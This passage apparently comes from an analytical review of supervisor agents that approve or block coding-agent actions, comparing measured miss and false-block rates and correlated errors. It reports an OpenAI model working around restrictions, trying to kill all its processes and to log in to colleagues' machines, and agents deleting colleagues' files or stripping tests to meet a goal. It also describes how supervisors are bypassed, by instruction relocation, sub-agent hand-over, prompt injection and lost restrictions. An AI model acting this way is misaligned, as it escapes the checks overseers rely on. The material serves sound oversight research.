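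*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to the effects of the command. Its example is "make clean", which runs whatever clean-up steps a project file contains. The command deletes temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. Auto mode can examine a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the text appears in the agent's tool calls, but it may have access to little more than the name of a script that was already in the project.

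The Caper system saves a copy of the agent's environment, runs the command in the original without network access, and records what changes. A model then reads a short report of the effects. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why the command was refused.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a harmless twin, with the same request and command but a tool that did only what it should. They gave the same supervising model different information:

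| What the supervisor saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Reading the dialogue made the supervisor more likely to treat any task as dangerous, but not much better at telling dangerous tasks from their harmless twins. Asking the model to predict the effects prevented more harm, but the model was still uncertain and blocked just as many harmless commands. Only observing the actual effects lowered both error rates. Adding the dialogue to the observed effects seems to have made the supervisor slightly worse, which agrees with Anthropic's finding about longer transcripts. But the difference is only about seven tasks, and each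 system ran each task once.

Auto mode did poorly on the same tasks, with 62.7% ending in harm, compared with 71.6% when there was no approval system. The researchers designed the tasks around harm that the text of a command doesn't reveal, and they ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so these figures don't estimate the product's usual miss rate. They do show that a strict supervisor can still miss harm when it lacks the information to detect it.

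The sandbox added only about half a second to each approved command. The larger limitation is that a trial run works only for effects that can be undone. For the branch deletion, Caper would report an attempt to contact the shared repository, but it couldn't delete the branches to see what disappeared. Wu and colleagues also didn't test Caper against tools that behave differently when somebody is examining them.

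### From single actions to whole runs

Auto mode and Auto-review both consult some of the history, but they decide only whether the next action may go ahead. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a slow set of software tests finish within five minutes. The agent removes one slow test, then another. Each edit is small, stays inside the project and serves the request. A supervisor might reasonably approve each one, yet after forty edits the tests are fast and check almost nothing.

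OpenAI also asks, "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" It began asking this after the long-running model described earlier worked around restrictions during internal use.

The instructions that a supervisor relies on can also get lost during long runs. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, and trained the new model to do better. Auto mode has a related weakness, because its classifier checks the transcript for the user's restrictions each time it makes a decision. When Claude Code condenses the early part of a long conversation to save space, a restriction such as "don't push" can disappear. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a formal rule, which doesn't depend on the conversation.

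OpenAI's whole-run monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. When it pauses a session, the user examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false. Auto mode and Auto-review usually have the agent try something else, but this monitor brings in a person at once, so every false alarm takes up someone's time. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has been tuning it to interrupt less.

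A whole-run monitor can't replace the check on each action. A pattern becomes visible only after some of its steps have happened, which is too late if one of them was irreversible. The monitor also has to read far more text, which Anthropic's experience suggests can worsen judgment.

Before restoring access to the model, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that everything they missed was low severity. It gives no counts, so nobody outside the company can calculate a miss rate. Because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction, the model didn't always attempt the same misaligned action again in the replays. The tasks also came from failures that somebody had already noticed, so the test is weak evidence of how well the safeguards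 would catch new kinds of failure.

The severity ratings also call for some caution, because two of the missed cases were rated low partly because the model's actions didn't work. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command happened to time out. In the other, it tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason, and failed.

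Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomed the decision to pause the model but criticised the general approach, arguing that anyone who patches one observed problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI says no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so the rest must be found through limited use under close monitoring. Both can be right, since a monitor built from known failures will catch them when they recur but may miss new kinds of failure.

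By October 2026 OpenAI had added more stages to its internal monitoring. It lists probes that read the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Presumably the stages that use little compute examine nearly everything, and those that use more examine only what looks suspicious, much as auto mode's filter selects what gets a slower check.

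### When agents delegate to other agents

Agents often hand parts of a large task to sub-agents, and can turn a vague request into a precise one when they do. Suppose the user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the main agent starts a sub-agent with the instruction "delete these 40 remote branches". In the sub-agent's run, that instruction appears where the user's message normally would. It names the action and its targets, so it counts as the kind of explicit intent that lifts a soft block. A classifier that saw only the sub-agent's run would have no evidence that the user's request was less specific. In *Ajar*, moving an instruction into the user's message was enough to get every call approved, which suggests that a lot could get through this way.

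Anthropic checks a task when the main agent hands it to a sub-agent, because at that point the classifier can still compare the task with what the user wrote and recognise that the agent chose it. If the task looks dangerous, the sub-agent doesn't start. Otherwise, each of the sub-agent's actions goes through the same sequence of checks as the main agent's.

When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier also reviews everything it did, along with its report. A task that started out harmless can go wrong if the sub-agent reads a web page with planted instructions, and its report could pass the problem on to the main agent. If something looks wrong, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. This check resembles a whole-run monitor for one part of the job, except that it can't undo the sub-agent's actions and leaves the main agent to decide how seriously to take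 the warning.

Checks at hand-over and return suit a chain of command, in which one agent assigns a task and waits for the result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents already cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools in this way. They do worse as long-lived equals with no clear hierarchy, and quirks that are harmless in one agent may add up to a bad outcome across many. Among equals, there may be no obvious hand-over to check. Claude Code's classifier now also reviews messages between agents before delivery.

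Larger teams can pass work along without sending messages. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers spent 28.7 hours writing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents claimed tasks and left notes for each other in a shared database. Anthropic gave each agent its own sandbox without internet access, and a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, including the edits that auto mode normally lets through. A second monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline. Because the agents had no internet access, a badly delegated task could waste effort or spoil part of the proof, but it was unlikely to harm anyone outside the experiment.

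## How often do supervisor agents catch what they should?

Published miss rates for supervisor agents range from less than 1% to 93%. They vary widely even for the same product. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's test and 81% of out-of-scope actions in a test that university researchers published soon afterwards. Much of the difference comes from the test cases. Some actions look dangerous whatever the user wanted, while others are wrong only because they break a limit that nobody told the supervisor about.

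### The developers' own tests

Anthropic published the 17% figure in March 2026, based on 52 real overeager actions, each included because an employee had refused it or a later check had flagged it. Anthropic also generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, such as sending sensitive files to an outside address, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them.

The classifier missed nine of 52 overeager actions, or 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (the 95% confidence interval). The intervals are narrower for the larger test sets, at about 4% to 7% for the miss rate on leaks and 0.3% to 0.5% for the 0.4% false-block rate on 10,000 ordinary actions.

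These intervals account only for chance. The set of 52 could not include overeager actions that nobody noticed, so if people and classifiers tend to overlook the same kinds of action, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

Leaks are probably easier to catch because private data going to an unknown address looks wrong whatever the user asked for. Judging an overeager action requires working out what the user agreed to, which is where the classifier usually went wrong. For example, it accepted "Clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, or treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. It wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

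OpenAI's Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases, according to figures that Trębacz and colleagues published in April 2026. These figures look better than Anthropic's, but the two results don't establish that either supervisor is better. Anthropic used real overeager actions, and Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate on synthetic ones lies inside Anthropic's interval. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate an interval for their figures.

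The 99.3% refusal rate covers only attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data to outsiders. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the refusal rate fell to 90.2%, making the miss rate about fourteen times as high. They say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to refuse, and that their researchers often agreed. If so, many of these "misses" are disagreements about how much harm justifies a refusal.

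To measure false blocks, OpenAI ran the reviewer on requests its employees had approved by hand, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% probably overstates its false-block rate on such requests, since people also approve things they should refuse. Most actions never leave the sandbox, so the refusals amount to 0.07% of all the agent's actions.

Anthropic published more results in August. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, a UK safety company, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

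Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The Claude result says little about the classifier, because attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without any supervisor. Attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded 19.03% of the time when it ran with full access, so Auto-review and its sandbox together prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted "more independent confirmation".

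### Tests by outsiders

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave some room for interpretation. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 simulated operations tasks in which an agent must cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or clean up branches. An answer key for each task lists what the agent may change and what it must leave alone. The two often resemble each other. For example, the agent may be allowed to change the user's job for one ticket but not a colleague's job with a similar name.

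Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unacceptable under the answer key. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81% (interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, a false-block rate of about 20%, which is fifty times the rate Anthropic measured on everyday work.

Ji and colleagues had Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, compare each action with the answer key. A person independently labelled 50 actions and agreed with the model on 44. Reversing all six disputed labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, so labelling errors can't explain the result. This check can't show whether the answer key was fair, because the person used the same key.

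Part of the 81% comes from actions the classifier never judged. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without review. Of the 253 actions, 93 were such edits, and 51 of those were out of scope. In most of the 51, the agent was supposed to delete stored files but instead edited the list that represented them in the simulation. With a real storage service, editing a local list would often delete nothing, so the benchmark may exaggerate this gap. Ji and colleagues reply that some teams do keep the settings of live systems in project files.

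The classifier also performed poorly on the actions it reviewed. It missed 64 of 91 out-of-scope actions (70%) and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. In the branch tasks, where it reviewed every action, it let through 17 of 22 out-of-scope actions, even though Anthropic gives "clean up old branches" as an example of a request that auto mode should handle cautiously. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier responds more to how many targets a command has than to whether the user authorized each one. It missed 94% of out-of-scope actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide range, although the mix of tasks accounts for some of that difference.

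Overall, auto mode only slightly raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% without a supervisor to 32.8% with one. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose cases at the edge of what the user had authorized.

Wu and colleagues, who built the Caper system, also ran auto mode on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which an ordinary development request can lead to a particular harm, such as a leaked password. The agent caused the harm in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval system. This suggests that the supervisor prevented about a quarter of the harm, but the comparison is rough because the unsupervised agent ran in different software.

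The broadest outside test is by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In November 2026 they reported results for Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the AmPermBench tasks. They labelled actions by checking the targets against the answer key automatically, without a model as judge. The supervisors approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. Here are the main measurements together:

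| Who ran the test | Supervisor | Bad actions in the test | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex | Synthetic overeager actions, number not reported | 9.7% | About 0.9% |
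| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex | Synthetic prompt injections, number not reported | 0.7% | About 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues | Claude Code | 142 actions outside the answer key | 81% | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code | 24 actions outside the answer key | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | Codex | 84 actions outside the answer key | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen Code | 35 actions outside the answer key | 80% | 31% |

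The last three rows can't be used to rank the products, because each supervisor judged its own agent's actions and some agents overstepped more often than others. The Claude Code figure is also unstable. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions to its classifier twice, it missed 10 and then 16, compared with 13 the first time.

On these tasks, a supervisor's block was little or no evidence that the agent had done anything wrong. Claude Code's supervisor blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorized ones. Codex's blocked 7% and 10%, and Qwen Code's blocked 20% and 31%, so both blocked authorized actions more often than out-of-scope ones. None of the differences was statistically significant.

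### Rules that nobody stated

Yang and colleagues then looked for the rule that each of the 143 out-of-scope actions had broken. For 132 of them, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, for example, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't say whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the supervisor approved.

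Ji and colleagues had said that their answer key mechanically applied the limits in each request. But Yang and colleagues' count suggests that the key often included limits that were not in the request.

It is debatable whether approving such an action is a mistake. The supervisor had no rule against it, and the action fit the words of the request. But a sensible colleague wouldn't delete other people's files without asking, and Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized. A supervisor that applied this instruction strictly would also have blocked many acceptable actions, because the agent had often chosen their targets on its own too. Without a rule covering such actions, the supervisor could be strict or lenient, but it had no good way to tell them from the acceptable ones.

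To find out what would help, Yang and colleagues resubmitted the recorded actions to the supervisors without carrying them out, changing one condition at a time.

They first tried a stronger model from the same company. Codex's supervisor went from 77 misses out of 84 to 82, and Qwen Code's went from 25 out of 35 to 26. Claude Code's appeared to improve, from 10 misses out of 24 to 1, but the stronger Claude model had refused to answer every time the slower stage consulted it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. Trębacz and colleagues report that stronger models do better in OpenAI's tests at recognising risks and working out what the user wants. Both findings can be true, because a model that is better at recognising danger still can't know about a limit that exists only in an answer key.

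More information about the targets didn't reliably reduce misses either. Yang and colleagues tested nine models in ten configurations, all using the same checking procedure. The overall miss rate was 58% when the models saw only the request and the agent's tool calls, 62% when they also saw what the tools had returned, and 59% when they were also told each target's owner and status. The extra information did reduce false blocks, from 25% to 16%. With all of it, Claude Sonnet 5 missed fewer out-of-scope actions, but GPT-5.6 Luna missed more. Even when a supervisor knows that a file belongs to a colleague, it still has to judge whether the user's permission covers deleting it.

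Finally, they added one statement of the missing rules to each request. For the stale files, it said that the agent could delete only those in the development environment that belonged to the user and to a particular part of the software. It described the limits without listing the files. The same supervisors then judged the same actions again:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rules stated |
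|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Making a supervisor stricter normally reduces misses but increases false blocks, whereas stating the rules reduced both. The miss rate also fell in all ten configurations of the common procedure. A supervisor can enforce only the scope somebody has given it, which is the best available explanation for the gap between the developers' figures and the outsiders'.

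The improvement is probably close to the best case, because Yang and colleagues derived their statements from the answer key. The test therefore measured how well a supervisor applies rules that are complete and correct. Real users would have to think of ownership, environment and component before the agent started work. Yang and colleagues didn't test partial or mistaken rules, or measure how often a supervisor would need to ask for clarification.

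Stating the rules also changed what the agents did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because blocked attempts to save notes left tasks unfinished. The agents had overstepped mainly because they didn't know the limits, so once they were told, the supervisor had nothing to catch. These results don't show whether a supervisor would catch an agent that knew the limits and ignored them.

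### Errors that remain when the rules are clear

A supervisor with complete rules may still not know what an action affects. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, while the owner's name appears in the results of an earlier search. In the common procedure, when the models couldn't see those results, stating the rules didn't reduce the miss rate on job cancellations, which was 55% before and 60% after. The rate fell to 4% once the models could see the results.

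Anthropic decided to withhold tool results from its classifier because they could contain planted instructions and because including them led to poorer scores in its own tests. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, however, showing supervisors the results reduced the overall miss rate from 9% to 2% once the rules were explicit. The two findings come from different cases, and Yang and colleagues didn't include planted instructions in what the supervisors read. Giving supervisors facts that ordinary software looks up, such as who owns a job, might provide most of the benefit with less danger.

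Codex's remaining misses had another cause. Its reviewer rates both how clearly the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it gave low authorization ratings to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually noting that the effect was small or reversible. This resembles OpenAI's explanation that its missed cases weren't serious enough to refuse. An organisation that wants its limits enforced even when a violation would do little harm has to include that in the rules.

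Some models have trouble applying even explicit permissions. Jing, Chen and colleagues gave eight automated checkers the policy, the request and the evidence of permission, then changed only the evidence (*Same Operation, Different Permission*, 2026). For example, a refund is acceptable while an employee's authority to issue it is active, but unacceptable once that authority is revoked. Two of the eight checkers were right on all 160 test cases. Three others each let through 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and refused 8 to 15 of the 80 permitted ones. Another let through 58 of the forbidden operations.

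Jing and colleagues also found that a checker can look safe because it is malfunctioning. In one configuration, a small model let none of the 80 forbidden operations through, but it correctly refused only 22 of them. The other 58 were blocked because the software couldn't read the model's answer. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations went ahead. When the researchers forced the same model to answer in a fixed format, it still let nothing forbidden through and allowed 71 of the permitted operations. As with the refusals in Claude Code, reporting the miss rate without the false-block rate would have hidden the fault.

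A supervisor's accuracy also depends on how detailed its rules are. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested how well 23 models could identify which rules an action broke, such as a rule against permanently deleting data. With one-sentence rules, the leading models detected 85% to 90% of violations but interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. One reason is that the models checked each action against 23 rules, so even a small chance of a false alarm on each rule added up.

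Beno then added examples of what each rule covers and what it doesn't. Detection rates rose for all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 of them raised fewer false alarms. One model's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. However, Beno's company sells a product of this kind, and AI models wrote both the test cases and their labels. The examples also came from the same rulebook as the labels, much as the statements in the experiment by Yang and colleagues came from the answer key. Both results support spelling out exactly what a rule covers, but neither shows that an ordinary user would do this correctly.

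### Harm in real sessions

Benchmarks can't show how often real users leave out a rule that matters. Organisations want to know how much harm gets through, which depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous and how often the supervisor misses it. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions comes closer to measuring this.

Anthropic compared flagged sessions only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10: how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The rates mentioned earlier, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode, are for unrequested harm of at least that severity. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

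The most serious weakness is that the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the overall rate of harm would be the same in both modes. That could happen if blocked attempts tend to trigger flags, because the flagged auto mode sessions would then include many in which the classifier had already prevented the harm. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag or report how many sessions it graded.

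Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may prefer manual approval because mistakes there do more damage, so the manual group would have more chances for severe harm. A bias in the other direction is also possible, because people use auto mode for longer tasks, which give the agent more opportunities to go wrong.

Using a model as the grader is another problem, because it had to decide what counted as an explicit request. In a manual session, the user may have clicked to approve the action that did the damage. Anthropic doesn't say how the grader treated such clicks or how often people agreed with its grades.

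The comparison is still useful evidence that auto mode doesn't cause far more harm than the manual approval it replaced. It is much weaker evidence that auto mode cuts harm by more than half, and it can't show how auto mode compares with the careful review Anthropic recommends for high-stakes systems.

### How often a block is right

In the earlier example with 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, about five in six blocks were wrong, even though the supervisor performed as well as it had in Anthropic's tests. A formula shows what would change that proportion. Let *r* be the share of actions that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the supervisor catches and *f* its false-block rate. The share of blocks that are right is then

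*rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

In that example, *r* = 0.001, *c* = 0.83 and *f* = 0.004, so about 17% of blocks are correct.

The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, about two-thirds of blocks would be correct, but at 1 in 10,000, only about one in fifty would be. Neither company has published the true rate. OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions contained only seven refusals, so the reviewer caught at most seven dangerous actions, or fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all actions.

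Catching more of the dangerous actions would hardly change these proportions. Even if the supervisor in the example caught every dangerous action, only one in five of its blocks would be correct. Halving its false-block rate instead would make nearly one in three correct. A developer who wants users to take blocks seriously therefore has reason to reduce false blocks first, even if that means missing some dangerous actions, as Anthropic did when it added the slower stage.

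If a person reviewed only the blocked actions, about one in six would be dangerous, instead of one in a thousand. That should make it easier to stay attentive, because people are bad at finding rare targets. But the participants in Yan's experiment did no better when a model filtered out the safest actions for them. The reviewer would also never see the 17% of dangerous actions that the supervisor had approved.

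## When do the supervisor and the agent make the same mistake?

Adding another check, such as a second model or a person who reviews every action, helps only to the extent that it catches dangerous actions the supervisor approves. The same is true of the supervisor, which is itself a second check on the agent. Suppose an agent takes "clean up old branches" to include branches that belong to colleagues. A supervisor that interprets the request the same way will approve the deletion, however carefully it checks the command.

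### The chance that both fail

Let *a* be the share of cases that the agent gets wrong and *s* the share that the supervisor would get wrong. The chance that both fail on the same case is *a* × *s* plus the covariance of the two failures, which measures how much more often they coincide than they would by chance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the covariance in terms of the correlation *ρ*:

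chance that both fail = *as* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*s*(1 − *s*)).

The correlation is 0 when the failures are independent. If the two failure rates are equal, it reaches 1 when the agent and the supervisor always fail together. With failure rates of 10% each, the first term is 1% and the second is 9% times the correlation:

| Correlation | Both fail | Supervisor's miss rate when the agent is wrong |
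|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The last column matters most, because a supervisor is only useful when the agent is wrong. Even a correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the miss rate. A test built from other models' mistakes could therefore show a miss rate of 10% for a supervisor that misses 37% of its own agent's mistakes.

Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers allows a similar calculation for a classifier and a person. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. People caught 6 of those, so 110 got past both. If the failures had been independent, about 100 would have got past both (116 × people's overall miss rate of 910/1,053). Adding the person raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, compared with 90.5% if the failures had been independent.

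The excess of ten commands is small but probably not due to chance. People refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5.2% of those it missed. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one study in a hundred. People and the classifier were evidently both less likely to stop certain commands, but we can't tell from the counts whether they share a blind spot or those commands were really milder.

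The counts are also weak evidence of how a careful reviewer's errors would overlap with the classifier's. These testers missed 86% of the commands, so they would have added little even if their errors had been independent. Overlap matters more when the reviewer is better. A reviewer who caught 60% of dangerous commands, about the rate in Yan's small experiment, would bring the combined miss rate to about 4% if the two sets of errors were independent, but 11% if the reviewer missed everything the classifier missed.

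### Separate programs with the same bugs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions do.

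Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

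Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs, roughly a tenth as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared bugs came from mistakes that are easy to make. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled one case and forgot the other. In an early analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every shared bug had appeared at both universities, so shared teachers can't explain them. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent such bugs.

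The experiment covered one short program written by students, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other programs. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. But the main finding has since held up with coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agents, which ran models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

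Most of the agents' failures came from two of the fifteen launch conditions. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which can be different. Agents from different companies made this same mistake in different programming languages.

Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the first average, and two competent programs can easily outvote it. Voting can't remove the circle bug when two of the three programs share it.

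A broader study suggests that correlated failures remove much of the benefit of combining solutions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Combining five solutions by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

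### Models that agree on wrong answers

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions and found that pairs agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

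Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Such agreement still matters for oversight, since a judge that reaches the same wrong answer as the model it judges will mark that answer correct.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge written answers by 39 models without an answer key. The researchers also gave all the models the same questions in multiple-choice form, to measure how similar each judge's mistakes were to those of the model it was judging. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice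 version and the small Qwen model 41%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They counted only pairs from different developers, so companies copying their own earlier models can't explain the trend. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend, and its cause is unknown.

Two studies from 2026 extend these results to groups of newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8%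 for the best single judge.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are defensible readings of the sentences. But human annotators' errors overlapped less, and the corresponding figure for them was 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

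In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so measuring supervisors two at a time may understate how often a whole group fails. Adding newer models could lower the 5.2% but not raise it, and any errors in the answer key would have inflated it by making every model look wrong.

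These studies use questions with fixed answers. None measured the correlation that matters most here, between an agent's decision to take a dangerous action and its supervisor's decision to approve it. The results are a reason not to assume by default that agents and supervisors make mistakes independently, but they don't show which row of the first table describes a particular product.

### When a model judges its own work

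Using the same model as both agent and supervisor adds another source of error, because models tend to favour their own output. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and this ability was linked to a preference for that writing. One proposed reason for the preference is that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, which includes their own.

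Some of this preference may be deserved, since a good model often writes the better answer. To isolate the undeserved part, Khullar and colleagues kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared. Ten models rated code changes and computer actions, either in a new conversation or in a follow-up to the one where the model had produced them. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct in the follow-up. In one test, they were five times as likely in the follow-up to approve a code change that followed a planted malicious instruction.

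The bias was worse for bad work, which made the ratings less informative. In a new conversation, a model rated a working code change above a broken one about 99% of the time. When it rated the change in the same response that produced it, that fell to 89%. Letting the model reason longer didn't reliably help.

The bias arose when the action appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, especially if the model had just produced it. Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. When the researchers inserted somebody else's action into the model's part of the conversation, the bias shrank or disappeared. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well it checks itself in use.

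### When the agent is more capable than its supervisor

Checking every action with the best available model is expensive, so a supervisor may be weaker than the agent. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play four games in which one player oversees another. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points behind scores about one point in eleven games on average. When the supervisor was 400 points behind the agent, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate but only 9.4% to 13.5% in the other three games, even with the option of using a chain of progressively stronger supervisors.

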